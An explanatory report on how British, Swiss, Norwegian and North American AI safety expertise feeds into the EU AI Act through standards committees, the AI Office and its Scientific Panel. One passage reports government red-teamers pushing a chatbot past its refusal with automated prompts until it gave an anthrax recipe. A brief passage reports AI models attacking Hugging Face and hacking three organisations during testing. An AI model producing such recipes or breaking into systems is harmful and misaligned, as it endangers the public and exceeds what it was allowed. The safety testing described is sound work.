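# How AI safety expertise from outside the European Union reaches EU AI rules

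## Who stands outside the EU's AI rules, and what do they know that the EU needs?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's binding law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets rules for companies that sell or use AI in the Union's 27 member states. To apply it, regulators need to know how AI systems fail and how to test them, and much of that knowledge is in countries that had no part in passing the law. A British government institute tests unreleased models for dangerous abilities, and American companies build many of those models. These countries can share what they know through standards committees, expert panels, staff loans, cooperation between national testing institutes and agreements to accept one another's certificates.

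The European Union is a regulatory bloc, a group of states that follow common rules made by shared institutions. The European Commission, its executive, proposes a law, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopt it. The EU is the case to study because no other bloc is known to have a binding AI law. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a law firm's guide, describes the Act as the first comprehensive legal framework of its kind. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024, and the African Union adopted a strategy the same year that creates no duties for companies. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and larger, has drawn up a treaty on AI, but each country that ratifies it writes and enforces its own law.

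### Where the AI Act depends on technical knowledge

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, leaves most others nearly untouched and puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. For some systems, an outside organisation must do this check.

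The requirements are broad. Article 15, for instance, calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no maximum error rate for software that ranks job applicants and no procedure for testing whether an attacker can fool a face-recognition system.

Technical standards supply that detail. The European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas: risk management, dataset quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, providers' quality management, and conformity assessment. In June 2021, the two bodies set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to draft AI standards. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the law, unless they can prove otherwise. The people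 who write the standards therefore decide much of what the Act means in practice.

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and power chatbots. Every provider must document its model. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The 2024 text presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations, and the Commission can designate other models too. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported the risks the Commission has in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Few people anywhere have experience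 of measuring these risks in software.

A voluntary code of practice, endorsed by the Commission, explains how a provider can meet these duties. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, judges whether a provider has done enough. The European Commission says the office can evaluate a model itself, demand information and impose penalties. A board of member-state representatives, a forum of interested groups and a Scientific Panel of independent experts advise the office.

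### When the rules apply

The Act applies in stages. Its high-risk requirements, the most demanding stage, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The EU delayed them because the standards committee needed time to publish its standards, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The Commission had first proposed that the delay depend on when standards and testing bodies were ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* described during negotiations. The final text sets fixed dates instead, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

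The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the following stages, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026) adds the deadline for older general-purpose models.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses; duty to ensure that staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office; most transparency rules |
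| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The AI Office is already enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Anyone who wants to influence the standards for high-risk AI systems has about another year before companies must comply.

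### Four kinds of outsider

EU law uses one term, "third country", for every state that is not a member. The term covers very different relationships.

Britain left the EU in January 2020 after 47 years as a member, fifteen months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its officials and companies know how Brussels works but no longer have a place there. Britain also has no general AI law of its own. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In October 2026 its AI minister was still speaking of future legislation, saying in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government would legislate "wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026).

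Switzerland never joined the EU, and in 1992 its voters rejected the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the single market to some non-members. It has instead negotiated many treaties with the EU, topic by topic, including one on accepting product tests. Where no treaty applies, Switzerland decides for itself whether to copy EU law. In February 2025, its government chose to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty and adapt existing Swiss laws rather than copy the AI Act.

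Norway, like Iceland and Liechtenstein, is part of the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). It adopts most single-market law once a joint committee has added the law to the EEA agreement. The EU consults Norwegian officials while it prepares a rule, but no Norwegian minister or member of parliament votes on the result.

Canada and the United States are not part of the EU's single market and do not have to follow its rules. Both have government bodies that study AI safety, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States.

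### Why the Act reaches their companies anyway

According to Cooley, the Act applies to anyone who places AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. A London company that sells recruitment software to a Dutch employer has the same duties as a competitor in Lyon. The Act also covers a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. The EU can fine companies that break the rules or bar them from its market. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

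Companies can have commercial reasons to follow the EU's AI rules even where the law doesn't require it. Meyers (2024, *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large*) expected that developers of the most advanced models might comply with the rules everywhere, because running separate versions for separate markets is costly and a model improves with more users. Economists and lawyers call this the "Brussels effect". By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meyers thought the effect would be weaker for rules on how businesses use AI, because a business can use it differently in each country. Apple, for example, had held back some AI features only in the EU.

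Foreign companies therefore have a stake in the details of the Act, and their governments have a reason to send experts to Brussels. Whether the EU needs those experts depends on what they can offer.

### What AI safety expertise consists of

Some of this knowledge is about how to test models. The best-known government body doing this work is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) describes a test in which four specialists asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model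 and obtain hacking tips. In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human 20 hours.

AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, and other national institutes and independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere use it, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But The Star also reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, so an EU official can download Inspect without learning which attacks worked.

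Running these methods also takes staff. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly 200, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. It reports funding of £66 million a year. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the months before August 2026, with over 40 in its safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. These figures come from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. On 31 July the Commission announced another 38 posts, which would bring the total to around 180.

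The two totals are similar, but AISI studies advanced models and enforces nothing, while the AI Office is responsible for the whole Act and includes lawyers and administrators in its headcount. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. Directly comparable current budgets are harder to find. Transformer, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, compares €46.5 million for the AI Office with the £100 million AISI began with. In the United States, the comparable government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received only $10 million in fiscal 2026, FedScoop reported, so American expertise is mostly in the companies.

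Transformer attributes the gap partly to the Commission's rule that its staff must be EU citizens, while AISI can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Hiring in Brussels also takes months, and candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Salaries in the Office's job postings ran from $55,000 to $120,000, whereas AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface added that the pool of European AI specialists is small and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The Office's safety unit did recruit Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, and at least two of the Office's staff moved the other way in 2025.

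Access to models before release is harder to get than staff. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, The Star reported, and published its findings six days after the announcement. Anthropic has since offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. According to DSIT (2026), the annual report of AISI's parent ministry, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

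Those agreements are voluntary, and events in September 2026 showed how much they depend on Washington. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI so that it could first make sure American systems were secure, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Access returned after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance. However, an executive order provides for the US government to preview certain models, on a voluntary basis, before any other trusted partner, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains.

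Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel providers to hand over information and, where necessary, give access to a model, which AISI cannot do. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so a developer that has not yet released a model in Europe has less reason to share it with the AI Office than with a tester it already works with.

The companies that suffer or cause AI incidents are the first to know about them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Days later Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. American companies hold the detailed records of what those models did. The Act helps the EU here by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

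Officials who supervise AI testing have to be able to tell a thorough evaluation from a weak one, even if companies do the testing. AISI's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, including models from companies with large safety teams. An office that relied on the developers' own tests would probably have missed some of them. Meyers doubted that public authorities need deep testing skills of their own, and the argument has some merit. On this view, developers understand their systems better than any regulator, nobody yet knows how to test AI effectively, and the Act sensibly makes companies do the testing while officials supervise. Britain and the EU could also make do with fewer specialists and share their findings.

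### Drafting, voting and testing

How much a country gains from sharing its expertise depends on whether its people can help draft the rules, whether they can vote on them, and whether the EU accepts the results of tests done in that country.

Drafting is the stage most open to outsiders. Meyers pointed out that the European standards bodies admit companies from outside the Union and usually decide by consensus, so a good technical argument can count for a lot. British ministers have similar hopes for AISI, which Narayan said would take a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. Voting is far more restricted. No non-EU country votes in the Council or the Parliament, although standards committees and expert panels have their own membership rules.

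Acceptance of foreign tests matters most to companies with a product to sell, because without it a system that has passed an assessment in Toronto or Zurich may need another inside the EU. Under the AI Act provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 39*, the EU may authorise a testing body from a third country to do the work of a European one only if the EU has an agreement with that country, however skilled the body is. The body must also meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

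## How do countries outside the EU help write the standards behind the AI Act?

People from outside the EU can help draft the AI Act's technical standards, and some already do. They have much less say once the drafting ends, because the national standards bodies of the European Economic Area make the final decision on any standard the Commission has requested. The main example of outside participation is the British Standards Institution (BSI), Britain's national standards body. It stayed in the European standards system after Brexit, and it says its experts led work on the first standard written for the Act.

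### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies. CENELEC handles electrical subjects and CEN most others. To produce a standard with legal effect under the AI Act, they need a request from the European Commission. According to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the first request on AI came in 2023, before the Act had passed, and the Commission replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the final law. The request sets a deadline and lists the legal requirements that the standards must cover. The national bodies then decide whether to accept it.

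JTC 21, the joint committee on AI, drafts the standards, and Danish Standards runs its secretariat. National standards bodies nominate the committee's experts, so a specialist in Manchester applies through BSI and one in Munich through the German body. Adam Leon Smith counted hundreds of experts from 35 countries in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. The EEA has 30 members, so at least five of those countries are outside it.

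Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the standards or vote on them. Seven have registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees how companies apply the Act. They explain the law and warn the experts when a draft departs from it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found several problems, including requirements with the wrong level of technical detail.

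Outside specialists can contribute most at this stage, for example by showing that a proposed robustness test misses a known attack. But some outsiders' expertise only partly matches what the standards cover. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, mostly studies general-purpose models, which JTC 21's standards for the Act don't cover. Its knowledge of attacks is most relevant to the drafts on robustness and cybersecurity.

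When a draft is ready, the national bodies publish it for comment, a stage called the Enquiry. Anyone in a country with a CEN or CENELEC member may comment, even without belonging to the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A Canadian researcher would have to send comments through one of the European members. BSI, the British national body, recorded 27 comments on its page for the quality-management standard, *BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence*.

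JTC 21 then works through the comments and prepares a final text, on which the national bodies hold a Formal Vote. According to CENELEC's *Formal Vote*, a member that votes against the text must give its reasons. Organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests may submit an opinion but cannot vote.

Non-EU governments have no formal role in the last step. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, which gives it the legal effect known as "presumption of conformity". A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

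### What BSI kept after Brexit

British companies and officials worried for years that BSI would lose its place in CEN and CENELEC when Britain left the EU. In 2021 the two organisations' general assemblies agreed to keep it under a new membership category. According to BSI's statement, reproduced by the British testing association BMTA, BSI can still send experts to technical committees, propose new standards, apply to run committee secretariats and nominate chairs. Its representation in the governing bodies changed, but it kept its seats on the Technical Boards, which manage the standards work.

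In return, BSI has the same duties as other members. It must publish each European standard as an identical British one and cancel any conflicting national standard (Radonde-Payen, 2022, *CENELEC to draw up a European standard*). It must also stop national work on a subject while a European standard is being prepared. *How are standards drafted*, by Small Business Standards, describes this "standstill" rule as a way to focus effort on the European text.

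In July 2026 BSI published a British Standard whose title refers to the EU AI Act, even though the Act doesn't apply in Britain. Standards are voluntary, so British companies can ignore it, but BSI can't issue a competing standard that contradicts it. Companies that sell in both markets mostly benefit, because they can work from one document. BSI's obligation would be a real constraint if Britain wanted its own approach to AI quality management, but it doesn't bind Parliament, which could still write different requirements into British law.

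The Norwegian and Icelandic standards bodies are CEN members from inside the EEA, so the EU treats their votes like those of member states. The Swiss body, like BSI, is a member from outside the EEA. The American and Canadian bodies are not national members, and according to CEN-CENELEC's *Structure and governance* only national members vote in CEN's General Assembly. Affiliates and other partner organisations attend as observers.

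### Whose votes count

A year after BSI secured its membership, the EU changed how standards bodies make decisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) has applied since 9 July 2023. It covers only standards that the Commission requests, which include all the harmonised standards for the AI Act. For these, national standardisation bodies alone may take three kinds of decision:

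- whether to accept or refuse the Commission's request;
- whether to start a new piece of work needed to fulfil it;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard.

The EU's stated reason was that standards made for its laws should reflect its own interests, policies and values. The preamble makes clear that BSI does not qualify as a "national standardisation body". Bodies from third countries may take part in the work, but they must not block a decision that the bodies of EU and EEA states support.

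CEN and CENELEC count every vote on requested standards twice, once for all members and once for the national bodies of the EEA countries alone (CEN, 2023). They call these bodies "Blue-type Members" (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). If the two results differ, the Technical Boards discuss the matter and the Blue-type Members decide.

Each country's vote is weighted based on its population, according to CEN/TC 278's *How we work*, a guide from CEN's committee on transport systems. The example below uses four invented countries and assumes, for illustration, that a draft passes if the countries in favour have at least 65% of the total population of the countries voting.

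| Voter | Population (millions) | Vote on draft 1 | Vote on draft 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, in the EEA | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Country B, in the EEA | 50 | Yes | No |
| Country C, in the EEA | 20 | No | No |
| Country D, outside the EEA | 70 | No | Yes |
| Share in favour, all members | | 130 of 220 (59%) | 150 of 220 (68%) |
| Share in favour, EEA only | | 130 of 150 (87%) | 80 of 150 (53%) |

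If all votes counted equally, country D would have blocked draft 1 and passed draft 2. Under the double count, the EEA members can adopt draft 1 and reject draft 2 however D votes. Britain is in D's position. It has one of the largest populations among CEN members, so it lost more from the change than a small country would have.

BSI still votes, and if the two counts give different results, the Technical Boards, where BSI has a seat, discuss the matter. The double count doesn't apply to standards that the Commission hasn't requested, which have separate approval criteria in CEN's *Voting policy*. For the AI Act, BSI can propose new work, but the EEA bodies decide whether it goes ahead.

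Most of the time this rule may matter little, because a draft that experts have negotiated for years usually reaches the vote with broad support. It matters when EEA and non-EEA bodies disagree. Even before a vote, a national body that can't block a standard has less bargaining power, and its experts have to rely on the quality of their arguments.

### The first AI Act standard

JTC 21's first finished standard for the Act is EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A quality management system is the set of written procedures a company follows to design, check and monitor what it sells. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one.

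Companies already had general standards for this. ISO 9001 covers quality management in any industry, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the management of AI. *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation by BSI specialists, compares both with Article 17 of the Act and finds that neither covers, for example, reporting serious incidents to the authorities or a strategy for complying with the Act.

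EN 18286 also defines quality differently from the ISO 9000 family, where it means how well a product meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. In EN 18286, quality means meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Recruitment software that pleases the employer who bought it but unlawfully discriminates against applicants would not meet that definition.

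A provider that follows the standard has to:

- write a strategy for complying with the Act;
- set requirements for each AI system and check at fixed points that the system meets them;
- control how it collects and manages data;
- keep technical documentation;
- monitor each system after sale and report serious incidents;
- set up procedures for communicating with the authorities.

A company with three high-risk systems can run one quality management system for all of them, but it needs separate evidence for each. The effort depends on the provider's size and the risk involved. The standard covers only part of the Act. Five separate drafts on other subjects, such as risk management and cybersecurity, were still unfinished when BSI gave its presentation in July 2026.

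BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) credits "UK BSI experts" and experts from other national bodies in the EU with leading the drafting. Others held the formal posts. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association for small firms, convenes the working group responsible for the standard. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from StandICT.eu, an EU programme that funds standards experts, names Christian Grafenauer of Germany as convenor.

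These accounts are compatible if British experts did much of the writing in a group that others chaired. But JTC 21 keeps its working papers confidential, so outsiders cannot check which parts of the text came from Britain. BSI also had a commercial reason to emphasise its role, because it sells training and certification based on the standard.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI announced the British edition on 23 July and said the standard provided a presumption of conformity with the Act. That was premature, because the Commission did not cite the standard until 14 October. A provider can now use EN 18286 to show that its quality management system meets Article 17, more than a year before the high-risk requirements start to apply.

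This standard is the best evidence so far that a non-EU body can help write rules with legal effect in the EU. It covers management procedures, while the technical tests for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity will come from the other drafts. Where the Act requires an outside check, a British company that follows the standard may still need an EU-recognised body to certify its product.

### International standards

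Countries without a seat in CEN can influence European standards through international ones. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The American, Canadian, British and Swiss standards bodies can take part in it as national members.

Under agreements between the European and international bodies, such as the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard can refer to an international standard or adopt its whole text. Under its terms of reference, which iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* reproduces, JTC 21 is to consider adopting SC 42's work. The Commission says that European standards should rely on international ones where possible. In late 2025 JTC 21's calendar included assumptions about when supporting ISO and IEC standards would be ready, so the EU's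 timetable depends partly on committees that include Americans and Canadians.

The Commission can still refuse an international standard that doesn't fit the law. The most important case is ISO/IEC 42001, which looked like an obvious basis for the AI Act's quality-management rules. The Commission found that it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act and that its management system has a different purpose. The standard covers whether an organisation governs AI responsibly and lets it choose among controls, while the Act requires proof that each high-risk system complies with the law. Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dated the AI Office's first warning about the mismatch to May 2024, five months after the standard was published.

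Much of the international work still carried over into the European text. Naderi and colleagues saw high overlap between the two standards in documentation, planning, management responsibility, staff support and performance review. A Toronto company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore have done much of the management work already, but it would still need the evidence for each product, which matters most under the Act. The comparison is BSI's own assessment, and BSI certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

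Leon Smith noted that another standard, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging by AI systems, was being developed internationally. Logging has fewer legal concepts to disagree about than quality management does, so an international committee is more likely to produce a text that the Commission can accept.

The EU also works to shape international standards before they reach Europe. Its StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts, partly so that they can take leading roles in global standards bodies, according to the European Commission. European experts may therefore object to an American proposal while it is still in SC 42.

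### Foreign companies in national committees

American companies have a more direct route. Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, and a company based in California can put forward an employee of its German or Irish subsidiary. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, quoted an executive of the American software company Oracle who was "proud to be at the forefront" of AI standardisation.

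Each national standards body forms its position with the help of experts and companies in its country, and its vote counts among the Blue-type Members if the country is in the EEA. An Irish subsidiary of an American company can therefore help shape an Irish vote that counts in the final decision, whereas BSI, the British standards body, no longer has such a vote. A company with offices in several EU countries can try to persuade several national bodies.

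The Commission defends the presence of people who build AI systems because the EU gains knowledge from them. But a company's employee, or their employer, decides which problems to bring to the committee. Public testers, academics and civil society groups have different reasons for taking part. 5Rights, a children's rights charity founded in London, is active in JTC 21, so some foreign expertise comes from outside business.

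The number of JTC 21 experts who work for non-EU companies is not public. The online platform that JTC 21 uses shows only which national body appointed each expert, so an Oracle employee nominated by a German body would appear under Germany.

### The complaint about openness

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to fill this gap by looking up the members itself. Its count, as reported in *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, covered 143 members of JTC 21:

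| Type of member | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and consultancies | about 79 | 55% |
| Academics | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | about 28 | 20% |

Bram Vranken, a researcher at the Observatory, told Euronews (2025) that it was "deeply problematic" to leave public policy on AI to a private body. He argued that Europe has long relied on industry experts to specify how a lift or a toy should work, but that the AI standards also deal with bias, fairness and fundamental rights, on which engineers have no special authority.

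In July 2025 the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

The Commission replied that industry had to play a central part, because companies have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI systems. It argued that drafts have no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard, so the public's right to see EU law doesn't extend to them. It said that releasing drafts early would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

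The Commission cited a different count of the members. JTC 21's inclusiveness group had sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025, and the results suggested that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of them. The two counts may differ because the Observatory grouped consultants with companies, while consultants might call themselves independent. The questionnaire also covers only the experts who answered it. The full results are on a platform that requires a login, so the disagreement is hard to settle from outside.

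Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, she asked for a meeting on whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 25 November, she found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before it approves them and that it was working to involve more civil society groups. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which her office announced two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

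Her suggestions are not binding. Large companies already have people in JTC 21, so more openness would help smaller outsiders most, such as a Norwegian university or a Canadian safety institute, which could see what the committee was discussing without having an expert there. Publishing affiliations would also make foreign influence easier to see, and some EU politicians might then want to restrict it.

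### Faster drafting in smaller groups

The standards were already late by October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to try to finish the key ones by the end of 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* set out the changes, which the Technical Boards adopted at a meeting on 14–16 October. JTC 21 would form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The larger working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. The public Enquiry would remain, but if its result was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the Formal Vote and publish the standard. In that case, JTC 21 would deal with the Enquiry comments in the next version.

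Several members of JTC 21 objected, warning that the plan could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS. The six drafts included work on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where the experts had found it hardest to agree. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests.

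Supporters of moving quickly had a reasonable case. Companies couldn't prepare for the Act without standards, and a committee of hundreds can take a very long time to agree on wording. A standard that needs revision may be more useful than a better one that arrives after the deadline. But the EU later postponed the high-risk requirements, which weakened the argument for haste.

The new procedure did not exclude non-EU experts by nationality. A British specialist who was already active in JTC 21 could join the drafting group, and so could an employee of an American company's European subsidiary. CEN and CENELEC did not name the group's members in their announcement, so it is unclear how many came from outside the EU.

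It did narrow access for newcomers and anyone outside the group. Experts who would normally have helped to write a draft could only comment on it near the end. If a Canadian laboratory found a flaw in a bias test during the Enquiry, the flaw might still go into the published standard and stay there until a revision. EU experts outside the group faced the same limits, but their national bodies still had votes that counted at the Enquiry. BSI's vote could not decide the outcome, so it depended more on persuading people while the text could still change.

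## Can people from outside the EU join the bodies that apply the AI Act?

People from outside the EU can join these bodies, but more easily as advisers than as staff. Eleven of the 60 experts on the Scientific Panel, which advises the European Commission's AI Office, are nationals of countries outside the EU and the EEA. Two Canadians and an American helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Commission jobs are much harder for outsiders to get, because EU staff rules normally require citizenship of a member state.

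### Who can sit on the Scientific Panel

The AI Act created the scientific panel to help the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts and requires at least four-fifths of them to be nationals of an EU or EEA country. That leaves at most twelve places for everyone else. The Commission must also appoint between one and three nationals of each EU and EEA country. It may leave a country out if no suitable candidate applies, or if the country quotas would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

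Panel members serve renewable two-year terms. They sit in a personal capacity, so they cannot send a colleague in their place, AISI cannot hold a seat as an organisation, and a British member does not represent Britain.

Members must also be independent of AI companies. They may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. The Commission publishes their CVs and declarations of interests. This makes the panel much easier for outsiders to examine than JTC 21, whose members' employers are not public.

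The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2025) stated that applicants did not need EU citizenship. It asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and for expertise in at least one of eight areas, including testing what models can do, cyber offence, and measuring the computing power used in training.

The quotas exist because the Commission needed the member states' approval for the regulation and the states used this to secure seats, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act negotiations, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready to deal with the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use its exception and choose the best specialists, including people from abroad.

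The Commission found at least one national of every member state for the panel, which it appointed on 1 June 2026. The Commission's published list breaks down as follows.

| Nationality | Members |
|---|---|
| EU (all 27 states) | 47 |
| Iceland and Norway | 2 |
| Britain | 2 |
| Canada | 2 |
| United States | 2 |
| Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine | 1 each |

The two British members are Adam Gleave and Jacob Hilton. Seven EU states, including France, Germany and Poland, have three members each, the maximum. Switzerland's member counts as one of the eleven outsiders, although Zenner had expected Swiss nationals to count towards the four-fifths requirement. Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), as Norway and Iceland do, but it is not in the EEA, which the regulation also requires.

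The panel has eleven members from outside the EU, one below the limit. The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants, so it could replace one departing EU member with an expert from outside the EU and stay within the limit.

### What the panel can do

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the Office should class it as carrying systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 members on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand information, evaluate the model, require the provider to reduce the risk, or close the alert without acting.

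The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task would fail without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office can still refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the members assigned to help can see what the provider sends.

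The eleven panel members from outside the EU can't reach either threshold alone, but a British member's vote counts as much as a Belgian's. If all eleven and 20 EU members support an alert, the panel issues it, even if the other 29 members disagree. By contrast, EEA bodies can override BSI's vote on the standards for the Act.

Votes matter less in the panel's everyday work, which is mostly advising on how to test models, which models carry systemic risk and what tools the AI Office should use. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the panel's chair. It weighs their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and "security concerns". The regulation doesn't specify whether a member's nationality can be a security concern, so the Commission could keep a non-EU member away from a sensitive case without removing them from the panel.

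Members may start work on an alert without a request, but the Commission pays fees only for tasks the AI Office has asked for. A member who investigates a model on their own initiative therefore works unpaid, though the Commission can cover travel to meetings. Unpaid work is easier for someone whose employer already pays them to study dangerous models.

Experts who aren't members can also present evidence to the panel at hearings. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the panel's secretariat organise a hearing with outside groups, which could include a Canadian laboratory or AISI. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded.

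### Nationality and place of work

The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair. He is Irish, so he counts towards the EU quota, but he works in England. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced* lists him and two other panel members, an Italian and a Spaniard, as staff of the same research centre. Two more members, an Austrian and a Finn, used to belong to it, according to another university announcement. Five of the 60 members, none of them British, have therefore been employed or hosted by one British research centre.

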